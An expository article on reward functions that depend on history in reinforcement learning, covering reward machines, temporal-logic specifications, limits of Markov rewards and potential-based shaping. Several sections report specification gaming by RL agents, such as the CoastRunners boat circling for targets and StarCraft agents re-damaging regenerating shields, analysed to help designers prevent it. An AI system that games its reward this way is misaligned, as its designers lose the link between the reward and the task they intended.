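# Reward specification errors in tasks where the reward depends on history

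## Rewards that depend on history, and the machines that encode them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Somebody has to write the function that computes the reward, and the agent will optimise that function even if it contains mistakes.

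A reward function is hard to write when the task can't be judged from a single moment. A robot delivering coffee to an office, for example, has done something useful only if it picked up the coffee before it arrived. Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020) give more serious examples in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*: the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant follows a fixed sequence of operations, and legal procedures require documents in a particular order. They suggest that such tasks are more common in practice than tasks where history doesn't matter.

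### The decision process and its reward

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), a reward function r(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent sees the state s, takes an action a, lands in a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and receives r(s, a, s′). A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return from step t onwards is the discounted sum of rewards

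G = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

and the agent looks for a policy that makes the expected return as large as possible. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the fourth move is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, at the start. On the tenth move it is worth 0.39. Discounting therefore makes the agent hurry.

In a Markov model, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, and the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) points out that the assumption about rewards is often the less realistic of the two. A robot's movements are usually easy to describe without reference to its past, but its rewards are much harder to describe that way. The paper's example is an agent that should be rewarded for delivering coffee only if somebody had asked for it. The paper defines the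 reward as a function of the whole history up to the present, which makes it history-dependent (or non-Markovian).

Whether a reward is Markov depends on what the state records. If the state includes a flag for "coffee requested and not yet served", the coffee reward becomes Markov again. Bacchus and colleagues noted that finding a good set of flags by hand takes "considerable cleverness", especially if the enlarged state space is to stay small. They gave an algorithm that builds this space from a logical description of the reward.

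### The reward machine

Two decades later, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues proposed that designers write the memory down as a finite automaton (*Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). Their running example is an office building on a grid. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and some squares hold a coffee machine, an office, or a decoration that breaks if the agent steps on it.

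The automaton never sees the squares themselves. It sees labels, which are named events such as "coffee", "office" and "decoration". A labelling function L maps each state of the environment to the set of labels that hold there, and on most squares that set is empty. Given a set P of labels, a reward machine consists of:

- a finite set U of nodes, one of which is the initial node u₀;
- a transition function δ(u, σ), which gives the next node when the machine is in node u and reads the label set σ ⊆ P;
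- a reward function ρ(u, σ), which gives the number that the machine pays on that transition.

Each time the agent moves from s to s′, the machine reads L(s′), pays ρ(u, L(s′)) and goes to node δ(u, L(s′)).

Take the task "deliver coffee to the office once, without stepping on a decoration". Four nodes are enough.

| Node | Label read | Next node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | decoration | u₂ | 0 |
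| u₀ | coffee, no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | neither of these | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | decoration | u₂ | 0 |
| u₁ | office, no decoration | u₃ | 1 |
| u₁ | neither of these | u₁ | 0 |
| u₂ (decoration broken) | anything | u₂ | 0 |
| u₃ (delivered) | anything | u₃ | 0 |

Only one row gives a reward. Nodes u₂ and u₃ have no transitions to other nodes, so breaking a decoration permanently forfeits the reward, and a second delivery earns nothing.

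*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives coordinates for a successful run. The agent starts at (4,6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3,6), returns to (4,6), and goes down through (4,5) to the office at (4,4). The four moves produce the labels {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}. The reward machine goes from u₀ to u₁, stays there for two moves, and ends in u₃, giving rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1.

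If the agent instead skips the coffee and walks straight down from (4,6), the labels are {} and {office}, the machine stays in u₀, and both rewards are 0. The last move is the same in both runs, from (4,5) down to (4,4). A Markov reward must assign that move a single number, but the task requires 1 if the agent has collected the coffee and 0 if it hasn't, so no Markov reward can express the task.

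The cure is to let the agent see the node. The product MDP has as its states all pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a machine node, with

p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise;

r′((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = ρ(u, L(s′)).

The reward on the second line depends only on u, from the current pair, and s′, from the next pair, so it is Markov in the product. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) explain in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* that the rewards depend only on the joint state of the two systems. The history still matters, but the node now records the part of it that affects the reward.

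The successful run also shows why the policy must depend on the node as well as the square. The agent stands on (4,6) twice, and the correct move is left on the first visit and down on the second. A policy that depends only on the square has to treat both visits alike. In the product they are different states, (4,6) with u₀ and (4,6) with u₁. This makes the problem larger, with 432 states in the product compared with 12 × 9 = 108 squares in the grid.

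Any standard learning algorithm can run on the product. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues note in their fuller account, *Reward Machines* (2020, journal version 2022), that a policy earns the same expected return there as in the original environment with the machine attached. They also show that an agent with access to the machine can learn faster. If the agent enters the office without coffee, it can work out what the same move would have earned in node u₁, and so learn the way to the office before it has ever carried coffee.

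A reward machine has a finite set of nodes, so it can separate only those histories that a finite set of regular expressions can separate. It can count to three by using a node for each count, but it cannot keep an unbounded tally of visits to a square. The simple form used here also depends on its labels, because it outputs plain numbers and receives no other information about the environment. In the more general form that Toro Icarte and colleagues define, a node can output a whole reward function over environment states, so one node suffices for any Markov reward. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, object that the simple form cannot express even a reward for reaching one particular state unless someone has labelled that state, and that a person has to build the labelling function for every new environment and task.

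### Writing the reward as a formula

Some tasks are easier to state in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences, than as an automaton. LTL adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". "Always A" means that A holds at every step, "eventually A" means that A holds at some step, and "A until B" means that A keeps holding up to a step at which B holds. For example, "always not decoration" is a safety rule, and "not office until coffee" requires the agent to stay out of the office until it has been to the coffee machine. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) shows how to compile formulas about finite sequences into reward machines. Existing tools turn the formula into a finite automaton that accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy it, and the designer attaches a reward to acceptance. In the worst case, the size of the automaton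 is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but the paper reports that translation tools work well in practice.

Their formula for the coffee task has three parts:

always (not decoration), and
eventually (coffee and, from then on, eventually office), and
always (if coffee, then from then on office exactly at the final step).

The third part is needed because the machine checks the formula against the history so far at every step and gives a reward each time the formula holds. Once the agent has fetched and delivered the coffee, the first two parts stay true for as long as it avoids decorations. Without the third part, the agent would therefore receive a reward of 1 on every later step, wherever it stood. With γ = 0.9 and no end to the episode, a delivery meant to be worth 1 at the moment it happens would be worth 10.

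Bacchus and colleagues had encountered the same ambiguity in 1996. They used a logic that looks backwards, because they held that an agent should be rewarded for what has actually happened, and found that "reach the goal" could mean several things. A designer may want to reward the agent at every step it spends at the goal, only on its first arrival, or at every step after that arrival. These meanings are hard to tell apart in English but reward quite different behaviour, so the formula has to specify which one the designer meant.

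### Where the errors enter

Misspecification is a difference between the reward the agent receives and the one the designer intends. Reward gaming, which many authors call reward hacking or specification gaming, means earning a high specified reward in a way the designer did not intend. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game circles to hit the same bonus blocks and never finishes the course. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm. A better algorithm may make the problem worse, since it can find a loophole that a weaker one would miss. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish flawed rewards from a related problem, in which the agent breaks limits of its training environment that the developers took for granted.

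A misspecified reward need not lead to gaming. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a strict test for whether it can. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the specified reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the intended one. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), so that switching from π to π′ looks like an improvement but is a loss. If the agent may use any policy, including randomised ones, almost all pairs are hackable. The only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies identically and pairs in which one reward gives every policy the same expected return. The test can show that harm is possible, but it gives little information about how likely harm is. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a more practical threshold, under which an agent is reward hacking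 when optimising the specified reward leaves it with less intended reward than some baseline policy, such as typical human driving.

In a reward machine there are four places for a misspecification to hide, and the coffee task has room for all of them.

A machine with too little memory can reward the agent repeatedly for one delivery. If the designer leaves out node u₃ and lets the machine stay in u₁ after a delivery, the agent can step out of the office and back in, collecting 1 on every second move. The discounted reward from the first delivery on is then 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, instead of the intended 1. The machine in the later paper by Toro Icarte and colleagues prevents this by ending the episode at delivery. A designer who wants the episode to continue has to restore the memory that u₃ provided.

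**A wrong or missing transition.** Deleting the row that leads from u₁ to u₂ does more damage than the error that makes the agent hover at the office door, because that agent still brings the coffee. Without the row, decorations count only until the agent has the coffee. If the shortest way to the office then crosses a decoration, discounting makes that the best route, and the agent earns the full specified reward for a run that should have earned nothing. Such errors can go unnoticed for a long time. In the 2018 version of the machine, the rewarded transition requires only "office", while the later version requires "office and not decoration". The two machines always give the same reward on the published grid because no square carries both labels, but they would differ if there were a vase on the office square.

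A machine can have the right nodes and transitions but **a wrong reward value**. Skalse and colleagues describe a cleaning robot for which the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3, but the designer rounds all three to 1. The robot will then prefer cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are truly worth 2.5 together, to cleaning the kitchen alone, which is worth 3. If the kitchen were truly worth 2, the same rounding would do no harm, but nobody can tell the two cases apart from the specified values alone.

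A correct reward machine can still give the wrong reward if its detector reports the wrong event, and a detector's alarms can be false more often than its accuracy rating suggests. Parac and colleagues give the example of a coffee sensor that is 99% accurate both when coffee is present and when it is absent. Two of the 108 squares have coffee machines. If the agent is equally likely to be on any square, one reading per square gives on average 1.98 true alarms and 1.06 false ones, so the sensor is right only about 65% of the time when it fires.

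Under a Markov reward, a false sensor reading corrupts the reward for one step, but in a reward machine it moves the machine to the wrong node, and every later reward depends on that node. If the faulty sensor feeds the machine that computes the reward, the agent can get its reward of 1 by walking into the office empty-handed. If the rewards are correct and the sensor feeds only the agent's own record of where it is in the task, the agent fails because it is mistaken about its progress. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) describes a mining game in which the agent mistakes a lesser mineral for gold, heads for the depot, and fails the task. A more careful policy would dig at several squares before going to the depot.

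## What a reward without memory cannot express

No Markov reward can give the same rewards as the reward machine for coffee delivery, but a designer may not care about the exact values. Any reward is good enough if the agent that maximises it behaves as intended, so the remaining question is whether such a Markov reward always exists.

### Three meanings of "task"

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, show that the answer is no. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learning agent, Bob, only through a reward. Alice's task can take one of three forms:

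- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every policy in the set must have a higher expected return than every policy outside it. In the stricter version, the acceptable policies must also tie for the best return.
- **An ordering of policies.** Alice may rank some policies as great, some as good and some as bad, and leave the rest unranked.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** Alice ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. This lets her say, for instance, that Bob should reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or failing that a subgoal in under twenty.

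A reward expresses the task if the returns from the start state agree with all of Alice's comparisons. The environment and discount factor are fixed, and the policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state.

Abel and colleagues prove that, for each of the three forms, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward expresses. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction. Four policies are acceptable (always up, always down, always left, always right), and no Markov reward places these four above all the others.

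Alice avoids this difficulty if she accepts only "always up", since she can give a reward of 1 for each move up and 0 for anything else. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that a Markov reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal if that policy depends only on the current state. They still prefer to define a task as an ordering of all policies. In complex environments, training rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

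### A proof with two states

The smallest example has two states, X and Y, which the agent visits in turn whatever it does. In each state it chooses action a or b, and the task is to choose the same action in both. The policy ab chooses a in X and b in Y, and the other three policies are named the same way. The policies aa and bb are good, and ab and ba are bad.

A Markov reward consists of four numbers here: x(a) and x(b) for the two actions in X, and y(a) and y(b) for the two actions in Y. Starting from X, a policy that chooses i in X and j in Y has the return

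V(ij) = (x(i) + γ·y(j)) / (1 − γ²).

Now add up the two good policies, and then the two bad ones:

V(aa) + V(bb) = (x(a) + x(b) + γ·y(a) + γ·y(b)) / (1 − γ²) = V(ab) + V(ba).

The two sums are equal for every choice of the four numbers. If aa and bb were both better than ab and ba, the first sum would be larger, so no Markov reward expresses the task. Abel and colleagues prove the same result for the opposite task, in which the agent must choose a different action in each state. They add that no other discount factor or set of transition probabilities would make that task expressible.

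One bit of memory removes the problem. The bit stores the agent's latest choice in X, and the reward in Y is 1 whenever the agent's action matches the bit. With γ = 0.9, aa and bb each earn 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.7, while ab and ba earn nothing. The proof no longer applies because the reward for an action in Y now depends on what the agent did in X. An agent that plays a twice and then b twice also earns the full amount, so the designer must decide whether to allow switching. If the agent should stick to one action for good, the bit must store the agent's first choice instead of its latest.

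### Testing whether a reward exists

Alice does not have to find such a proof for each new task. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that takes an environment and a task and either returns a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. It relies on the fact that a policy's return is linear in the rewards:

V(π) = sum over all s and a of ρ(s, a)·r(s, a),

where ρ(s, a) is the discounted number of times that π is expected to take action a in state s. The transition probabilities determine ρ, so the only unknowns are the rewards. Each demand that one policy beat another is then a linear inequality, and linear programming can solve a system of these in polynomial time.

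There may be too many unacceptable policies to compare one by one. The algorithm checks only those that differ from an acceptable policy in a single state, which the paper proves is sufficient. It then looks for the largest margin ε by which the acceptable policies can outperform them. In the two-state example, the inequalities include V(ab) + ε ≤ V(aa) and V(ba) + ε ≤ V(bb). Adding them and cancelling the equal sums leaves 2ε ≤ 0, so the algorithm reports that no reward exists.

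To use the test, Alice must know the transition probabilities and list her acceptable policies, and a designer who knows that much may not need a learning agent. The rewards must also be free to take any value. If Alice restricts them to a finite set, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard for orderings of policies. Some tasks can also be expressed in each of several environments separately, but not by a single reward that works in all of them.

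Abel and colleagues also ran the test on randomly chosen sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The failures therefore extend beyond a few contrived cases, although random sets may not resemble the tasks that people want done.

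### Several goals, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate study three kinds of task that people do want. In each case they work out when a Markov reward is enough.

In **multi-objective** tasks, the agent has several rewards and a rule for trading them off. A single Markov reward can replace them only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. This excludes the rule of maximising the lowest expected return. For example, an agent might choose once between an action that earns 1 unit of the first reward and an action that earns 1 unit of the second. Either action leaves one return at 0, while a coin toss between them gives an expected return of 0.5 for each reward, so the toss is best under the rule. Under any single reward, the toss's expected return is the average of the two actions' expected returns, so it can't exceed both. This is also true if the single reward depends on history.

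In a **risk-sensitive** task, a designer may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such caution by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to the payoff. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can't apply such a function to the return G. If a new Markov reward ranks all trajectories as the old one did, and γ is at least 0.5, then its return must be a + b·G for some constants a and b, with b positive. An agent trained on it still takes the gamble, since a + 5.5b is more than a + 5b. The theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, so there can be exceptions in an environment where most sequences are impossible. A history-dependent reward can express the caution by giving the square root of G at the end of the episode, but its memory must then hold the running total.

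The third class, **modal** tasks, concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent need never go back, so you can't tell from its history whether it has obeyed. For a single known environment, a Markov reward is enough, because the designer can penalise every state from which the start is unreachable. Except in trivial cases, no single reward works for all environments. Skalse and Abate point out that LTL has the same limitation, because its formulas describe only what actually happens.

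### Putting the history into the state

A designer can avoid many of these limits by adding the history to the state. If the state contains the entire history, every history-dependent reward is a function of the current state and is therefore Markov. Abel and colleagues rule this out by treating the states as given.

The reply is correct, but the number of histories grows very quickly. In the coffee grid the agent has four moves at each step, so there are 4ⁿ possible histories of n moves from a given square, or about a million after 10 moves and about 1.1 trillion after 20. The product MDP for the coffee task has 432 states however long the episode lasts. A history also never recurs within an episode, because it gets longer at every step. An agent that learns a separate value for each history therefore couldn't use what it learned on its first visit to the office when it visits again.

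In practice the agent needs a summary of its history. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chatbot, which can interpret a user's "yes" only if it remembers what it asked. Their algorithm learns what to remember and how to act at the same time, from reward alone. The designer doesn't have to choose the agent's memory, but still has to decide which past events the reward should depend on, because the algorithm takes the history-dependent reward as given.

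*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) compares a reward machine, which is a designed memory, with raw history in five simulated control tasks. The agent had to move a cart or a robot arm to one side, then to the other, without leaving a safe range. In the harder version, it also had to return to the centre within 30 steps of reaching either side. Some agents received the last 5, 50 or 500 positions, and 500 covered a whole episode. Others had a recurrent neural network, which can learn its own summary of the history. The history-based agents did much worse once the deadline applied, while those with a reward machine met the specification almost every time. The 500 positions showed which sides the agent had reached and how long ago, which was all it needed, but the agents did not learn to extract this information. The history-based agents also trained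 on a different reward, so the form of memory may not explain the whole difference.

### Where finite automata stop

A reward machine cannot count without limit because finite automata recognise only regular languages. The standard example of a non-regular language is the set of sequences with some number of A's followed by the same number of B's.

To prove this, take a machine with k nodes and look at which node it is in after 1, 2, and so on up to k + 1 A's. There are more counts than nodes, so two different counts, i and j, must leave it in the same node. If i B's follow, the machine behaves identically in both cases, so it rewards both sequences or neither, although only the one with i A's should be rewarded.

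*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) points out that a reward machine can handle any fixed number of A's. Real episodes end, so a designer can usually set a maximum and add enough nodes to count that high. The practical limit is therefore often the size of the machine, which is a problem even for tasks that finite automata can express. If a robot may collect N boxes in any order, the machine needs a node for each subset of boxes already collected, or 2ᴺ in all. Ten boxes require 1,024 nodes, and twenty require more than a million. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) calls writing such machines by hand "tedious and error-prone".

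### Richer formalisms and what they cost the writer

**Numeric reward machines** shorten the description. *Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) first added features such as the distance to a piece of gold. In the 2025 version, a variable counts the boxes still to be collected, and the labels show whether the count has just fallen, reached its final value or done neither. The written machine stays the same size for any number of boxes.

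The numeric machine only makes the reward easier to write. Software has to expand it into an ordinary machine before the agent can learn from it, and the expanded machine is exponentially large again. Levina and colleagues reduce this problem by merging equivalent nodes and learning each subtask separately. The writer has to make sure that every variable is discrete and bounded, that it never increases, and that the agent completes at most one subtask per step. In their delivery example, the robot can't accidentally drop a box. If it could, the count might have to go up again, which the formalism doesn't allow.

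Pushdown reward machines can express rewards that finite automata cannot. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) gives the automaton a stack, a memory in which only the top entry is accessible. In one example, an agent must find treasure in a maze and return by the same route. On the way in, the machine puts each move on the stack. On the way out, it removes the top entry at each step and checks that the agent has made the opposite move. No finite automaton can do this for routes of every length.

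If the agent's policy depends on the whole stack, however, the number of cases again grows exponentially. With four directions and up to ten stored moves, there are about 1.4 million possible stacks. The maze requires only the top entry, which leaves five cases including the empty stack. For each new task, the designer has to work out how many entries are enough, and Varricchione and colleagues' procedure for checking this first solves the task with the full stack. An older extension, the counting reward automaton, uses counters instead. With two or more counters it can express anything a computer can compute, but the number of cases the agent faces grows with the values the counters can reach.

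The **Runtime Monitoring Language** (RML) is closer to a programming language. Engineers use it to check the behaviour of running software, and Donnelly and colleagues turn its monitors into reward machines. An RML specification can store a number and test it later, so three short lines are enough to express "as many B's as A's". In one experiment, the agent saw a number N between 1 and 10 and then had to visit a certain square N times. RML handled every value. The counting reward automata failed above 3 because the experimenters had written them only for values up to 3. That failure reflects the effort of writing each case by hand more than a limit on what counters can express.

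A monitor that stores numbers may have infinitely many states, in which case the usual guarantee that learning converges no longer holds. Nobody has yet worked out exactly what RML monitors can express or which questions about them a program can decide. A short specification can also be wrong. Donnelly and colleagues describe a task in which the agent must go to C if it has seen A fewer than three times and to D otherwise, but their printed formula swaps the two branches.

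Some extensions replace yes-or-no labels with numbers. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) keeps the syntax of LTL on finite sequences but lets each label take a value between 0 and 1. "Eventually A" then takes the highest value that A has reached, and "always A" takes the lowest. The agent can earn partial reward for getting close, which often speeds up learning. But the designer needs a labelling function that returns these values, and has to decide, for example, what counts as 0.7 of a success.

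**Signal temporal logic** (STL) builds formulas from inequalities on measurements, such as x > 3, and operators with time windows, so a formula can require the agent to be back at the centre within 30 steps. The method of Bozkurt and colleagues keeps a clock for each deadline that is still running. The list of clocks can grow without limit, so they cap it, at 50 entries in their experiments. When the list is full, the method discards any new entry and the reward attached to it, so an agent can satisfy the formula and still lose reward. The writer of the specification chooses the cap, every threshold and time window, and how much credit a near miss earns.

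Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, show how these choices accumulate. Their agent balances a pole on a cart while driving first to region A, on the left, and then to region B, on the right. It earned 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 while in B. In some training runs the cart stayed at A and earned 2 per step. The reward ranked B higher, but the learning algorithm had got stuck on a worse policy. They added a second machine that ends the episode if the cart stays on the left for 300 steps, starting between steps 100 and 200. All ten training runs then learned to reach B. The designer has to choose those three numbers by hand, and a limit much shorter than 300 steps could end the episode before a slow cart had time to reach B.

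## How agents game rewards that ignore history

Suppose a designer wants to reward an event only once, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the event has already happened. The agent then receives the reward every time it repeats the event, and sometimes it can earn more by doing so than by continuing with the task.

### The arithmetic of a loop

In a hypothetical boat race with a discount factor of 0.99, the boat gets a reward of 1 for hitting a floating target, and a new target appears in the same place 10 steps later. Crossing the finish line, 20 steps beyond the target, gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The designer put the target there to lead the boat along the course and meant the boat to get that reward only once.

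When the boat first reaches the target, it can start circling and hit each new target as it appears. Its return from that moment is

1 + 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 10.46.

If it takes the target once and then heads for the line, its return is

1 + 10 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 9.18.

Circling earns about 1.28 more reward than finishing the race, so the best policy never finishes. Circling remains the best choice because each return to the target puts the boat in the same state with the same options.

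Adding one bit of memory reverses the result. The bit starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the boat first hits the target, and the target gives a reward only while the bit is 0. Circling forever now earns 1 in total, while heading straight for the line still earns 9.18. Even a single extra circle delays the bonus and lowers the return to about 8.40.

A designer could also leave out the memory and raise the bonus. Any bonus above about 11.6 makes racing the better choice, but that threshold depends on how fast the targets return, how far away the line is and the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, racing is worth 2.22 and circling 1.54, so the boat would race even with the original bonus. With 0.999, circling is worth about 100 and racing 10.8. A time limit doesn't remove the problem either. If the episode stops after 100 steps and the boat can see the clock, its best policy is to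 circle until step 80 and then cross the line at the last moment.

This pair of rewards is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, because switching from racing to circling raises the return under the specified reward from 9.18 to 10.46 but lowers it under the intended reward, which includes the bit, from 9.18 to 1.

### Boats, shields and dungeons

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an actual case of this behavior in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game gives no direct reward for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored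 about 20% more on average than human players.

According to OpenAI, this was also more than anyone could score by completing the course normally. Circling was therefore better under the score the agent was maximising, and the agent had not simply failed to discover the finish line. Dharna and colleagues add that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had no lagoon. This kind of error also depends on the map, so a designer can't find it by reading only the reward function.

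A reward machine for CoastRunners could reward the targets only in course order. A boat that stayed in the lagoon would then soon stop earning reward, because the next rewarded target would be somewhere else. The machine would need only one node per target, to track which comes next, and it could start again after every lap. If it kept one bit for each target instead, the number of nodes would double with every target on the course.

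The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in StarCraft II, in which a separate agent controls each unit of an army. Its designers rewarded the agents for reducing enemy units' hit points and shields. Units of one race, the Protoss, regenerate their shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that instead of killing these units, the agents learned to wait for their shields to recover and damage them again.

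A single bit would not be enough here. If an enemy loses 50 shield points, recovers them and loses them again, the agents receive reward for 100 points of damage, although the enemy is no closer to death than after the first attack. One remedy would be to record the lowest level each enemy has reached and reward the agents only for pushing it lower.

In the dungeon game NetHack, the goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back to the surface. Agents succeed so rarely that a reward for this alone would teach them nothing, so researchers usually train them on the game's score, which also counts killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there. This is weaker evidence than CoastRunners that looping can earn more reward than finishing,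 because the NetHack agents may not have been able to reach the goal under any reward.

Memory in the reward helps only if the program can detect repeats. Dharna and colleagues also describe an agent that played Pokémon Red for a novelty reward. The program stored earlier screens and rewarded the agent only for a screen that differed enough from all of them. The agent left the first building, then stopped in a part of the starting town where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept combining into screens that counted as new. After the developer raised the novelty threshold, the agent explored the rest of the map.

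These stories show that such loops occur in quite different games. They don't show how often, because people tell them for being surprising. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) mentions three more from the Atari games Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist, where agents went round in circles for a small repeated reward.

### Extra rewards that cancel around a loop

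Designers often add rewards for intermediate steps because an agent may never reach the final goal by accident. Adding such rewards is called reward shaping. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, although they were part of the game's own score. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell found a way to add rewards without this danger. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives every state a number, and replaces the reward r with

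r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses when it moves back. To see what happens in a loop, ignore discounting for a moment and let the agent go from A to B to C and back to A. The extra rewards add up to

(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(C)) = 0.

Around a loop, each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the rewards sum to zero for any choice of Φ. The floating target's rewards around one circle sum to 1, so no Φ can produce them.

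With discounting, most of the terms still cancel. After T steps, the extra rewards have added

γᵀ·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

to the return, where s₀ is the first state and s_T the latest. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to nothing as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence this amount, because it depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same constant, and the ranking of policies stays as it was.

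Suppose the target's position has a potential of 5. A 10-step circle then adds 0.99¹⁰ × 5 − 5, or about −0.48. An endless series of circles adds −5 in total, and so does going to the finish line, provided the potential there is 0. If an episode ends in a state with a nonzero potential, the term γᵀ·Φ(s_T) remains in the return, and the agent may prefer one ending to another only because of that term.

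The StarCraft reward could use the same idea. If Φ is minus the enemy's remaining points, then (again ignoring discounting) draining 50 shield points earns 50 and letting them regenerate loses 50, so the agents would gain nothing by waiting. But a potential can only guide the boat towards rewards that already exist. It can't make hitting the floating target valuable in itself, so a designer who wants to give a reward of 1 for the first hit still needs the memory bit.

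### Potentials on the nodes of a machine

For a history-dependent task, the potential has to reflect what the agent has already done. For example, an agent carrying coffee has made progress wherever it stands. Each state in the product MDP contains a machine node as well as a position, so a designer can attach the potentials to the nodes, and the argument above applies unchanged.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials automatically. They treat the reward machine as a small decision process in which the agent can choose any labels, and calculate the best return from each node. For the four-node coffee machine with γ = 0.9, the best return is 1 from u₁ (has coffee), 0.9 from u₀ (no coffee yet), and 0 from u₂ (decoration broken) and u₃ (delivered). With these values as potentials, the agent receives the following rewards.

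| Step | Machine's reward | Added reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet, nothing happens | 0 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Fetch the coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break a decoration before fetching coffee | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Carry the coffee, nothing happens | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Break a decoration while carrying coffee | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Deliver the coffee | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Under the original reward, the agent gets no feedback until its first delivery. With the added rewards, it is penalized immediately for delays and broken decorations. The added rewards don't change how policies compare. The return for the four-move delivery falls from about 0.73 to about −0.17, and the return for wandering forever falls from 0 to about −0.9, so the difference between them stays the same. Toro Icarte and colleagues negate the node values before using them as potentials. This changes which steps earn higher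 rewards along the way, but the theorem holds for either sign.

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy for the reward as written, which may not be the policy the designer intended. If the target in the boat race gives reward on every hit, shaping subtracts the same constant from 10.46 and from 9.18, so circling still has the higher return. Shaping also doesn't fix the faulty coffee machine without node u₃, which rewards the agent for stepping in and out of the office. Potentials may even help the agent discover that trick sooner.

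### More capable agents can do worse

Agents often need skill to exploit a loop. The CoastRunners agent, for example, timed its circle to hit the targets as they reappeared. In the boat race above, if the boat needs at least 12 steps to complete a circle, circling is worth about 8.80 and racing about 9.18, so the boat finishes the race, as the designer wanted. If further training shortens the circle to 11 steps, circling is worth about 9.55 and the boat stops finishing. Its specified return rises by less than 0.4, while its intended return falls from 9.18 to 1.

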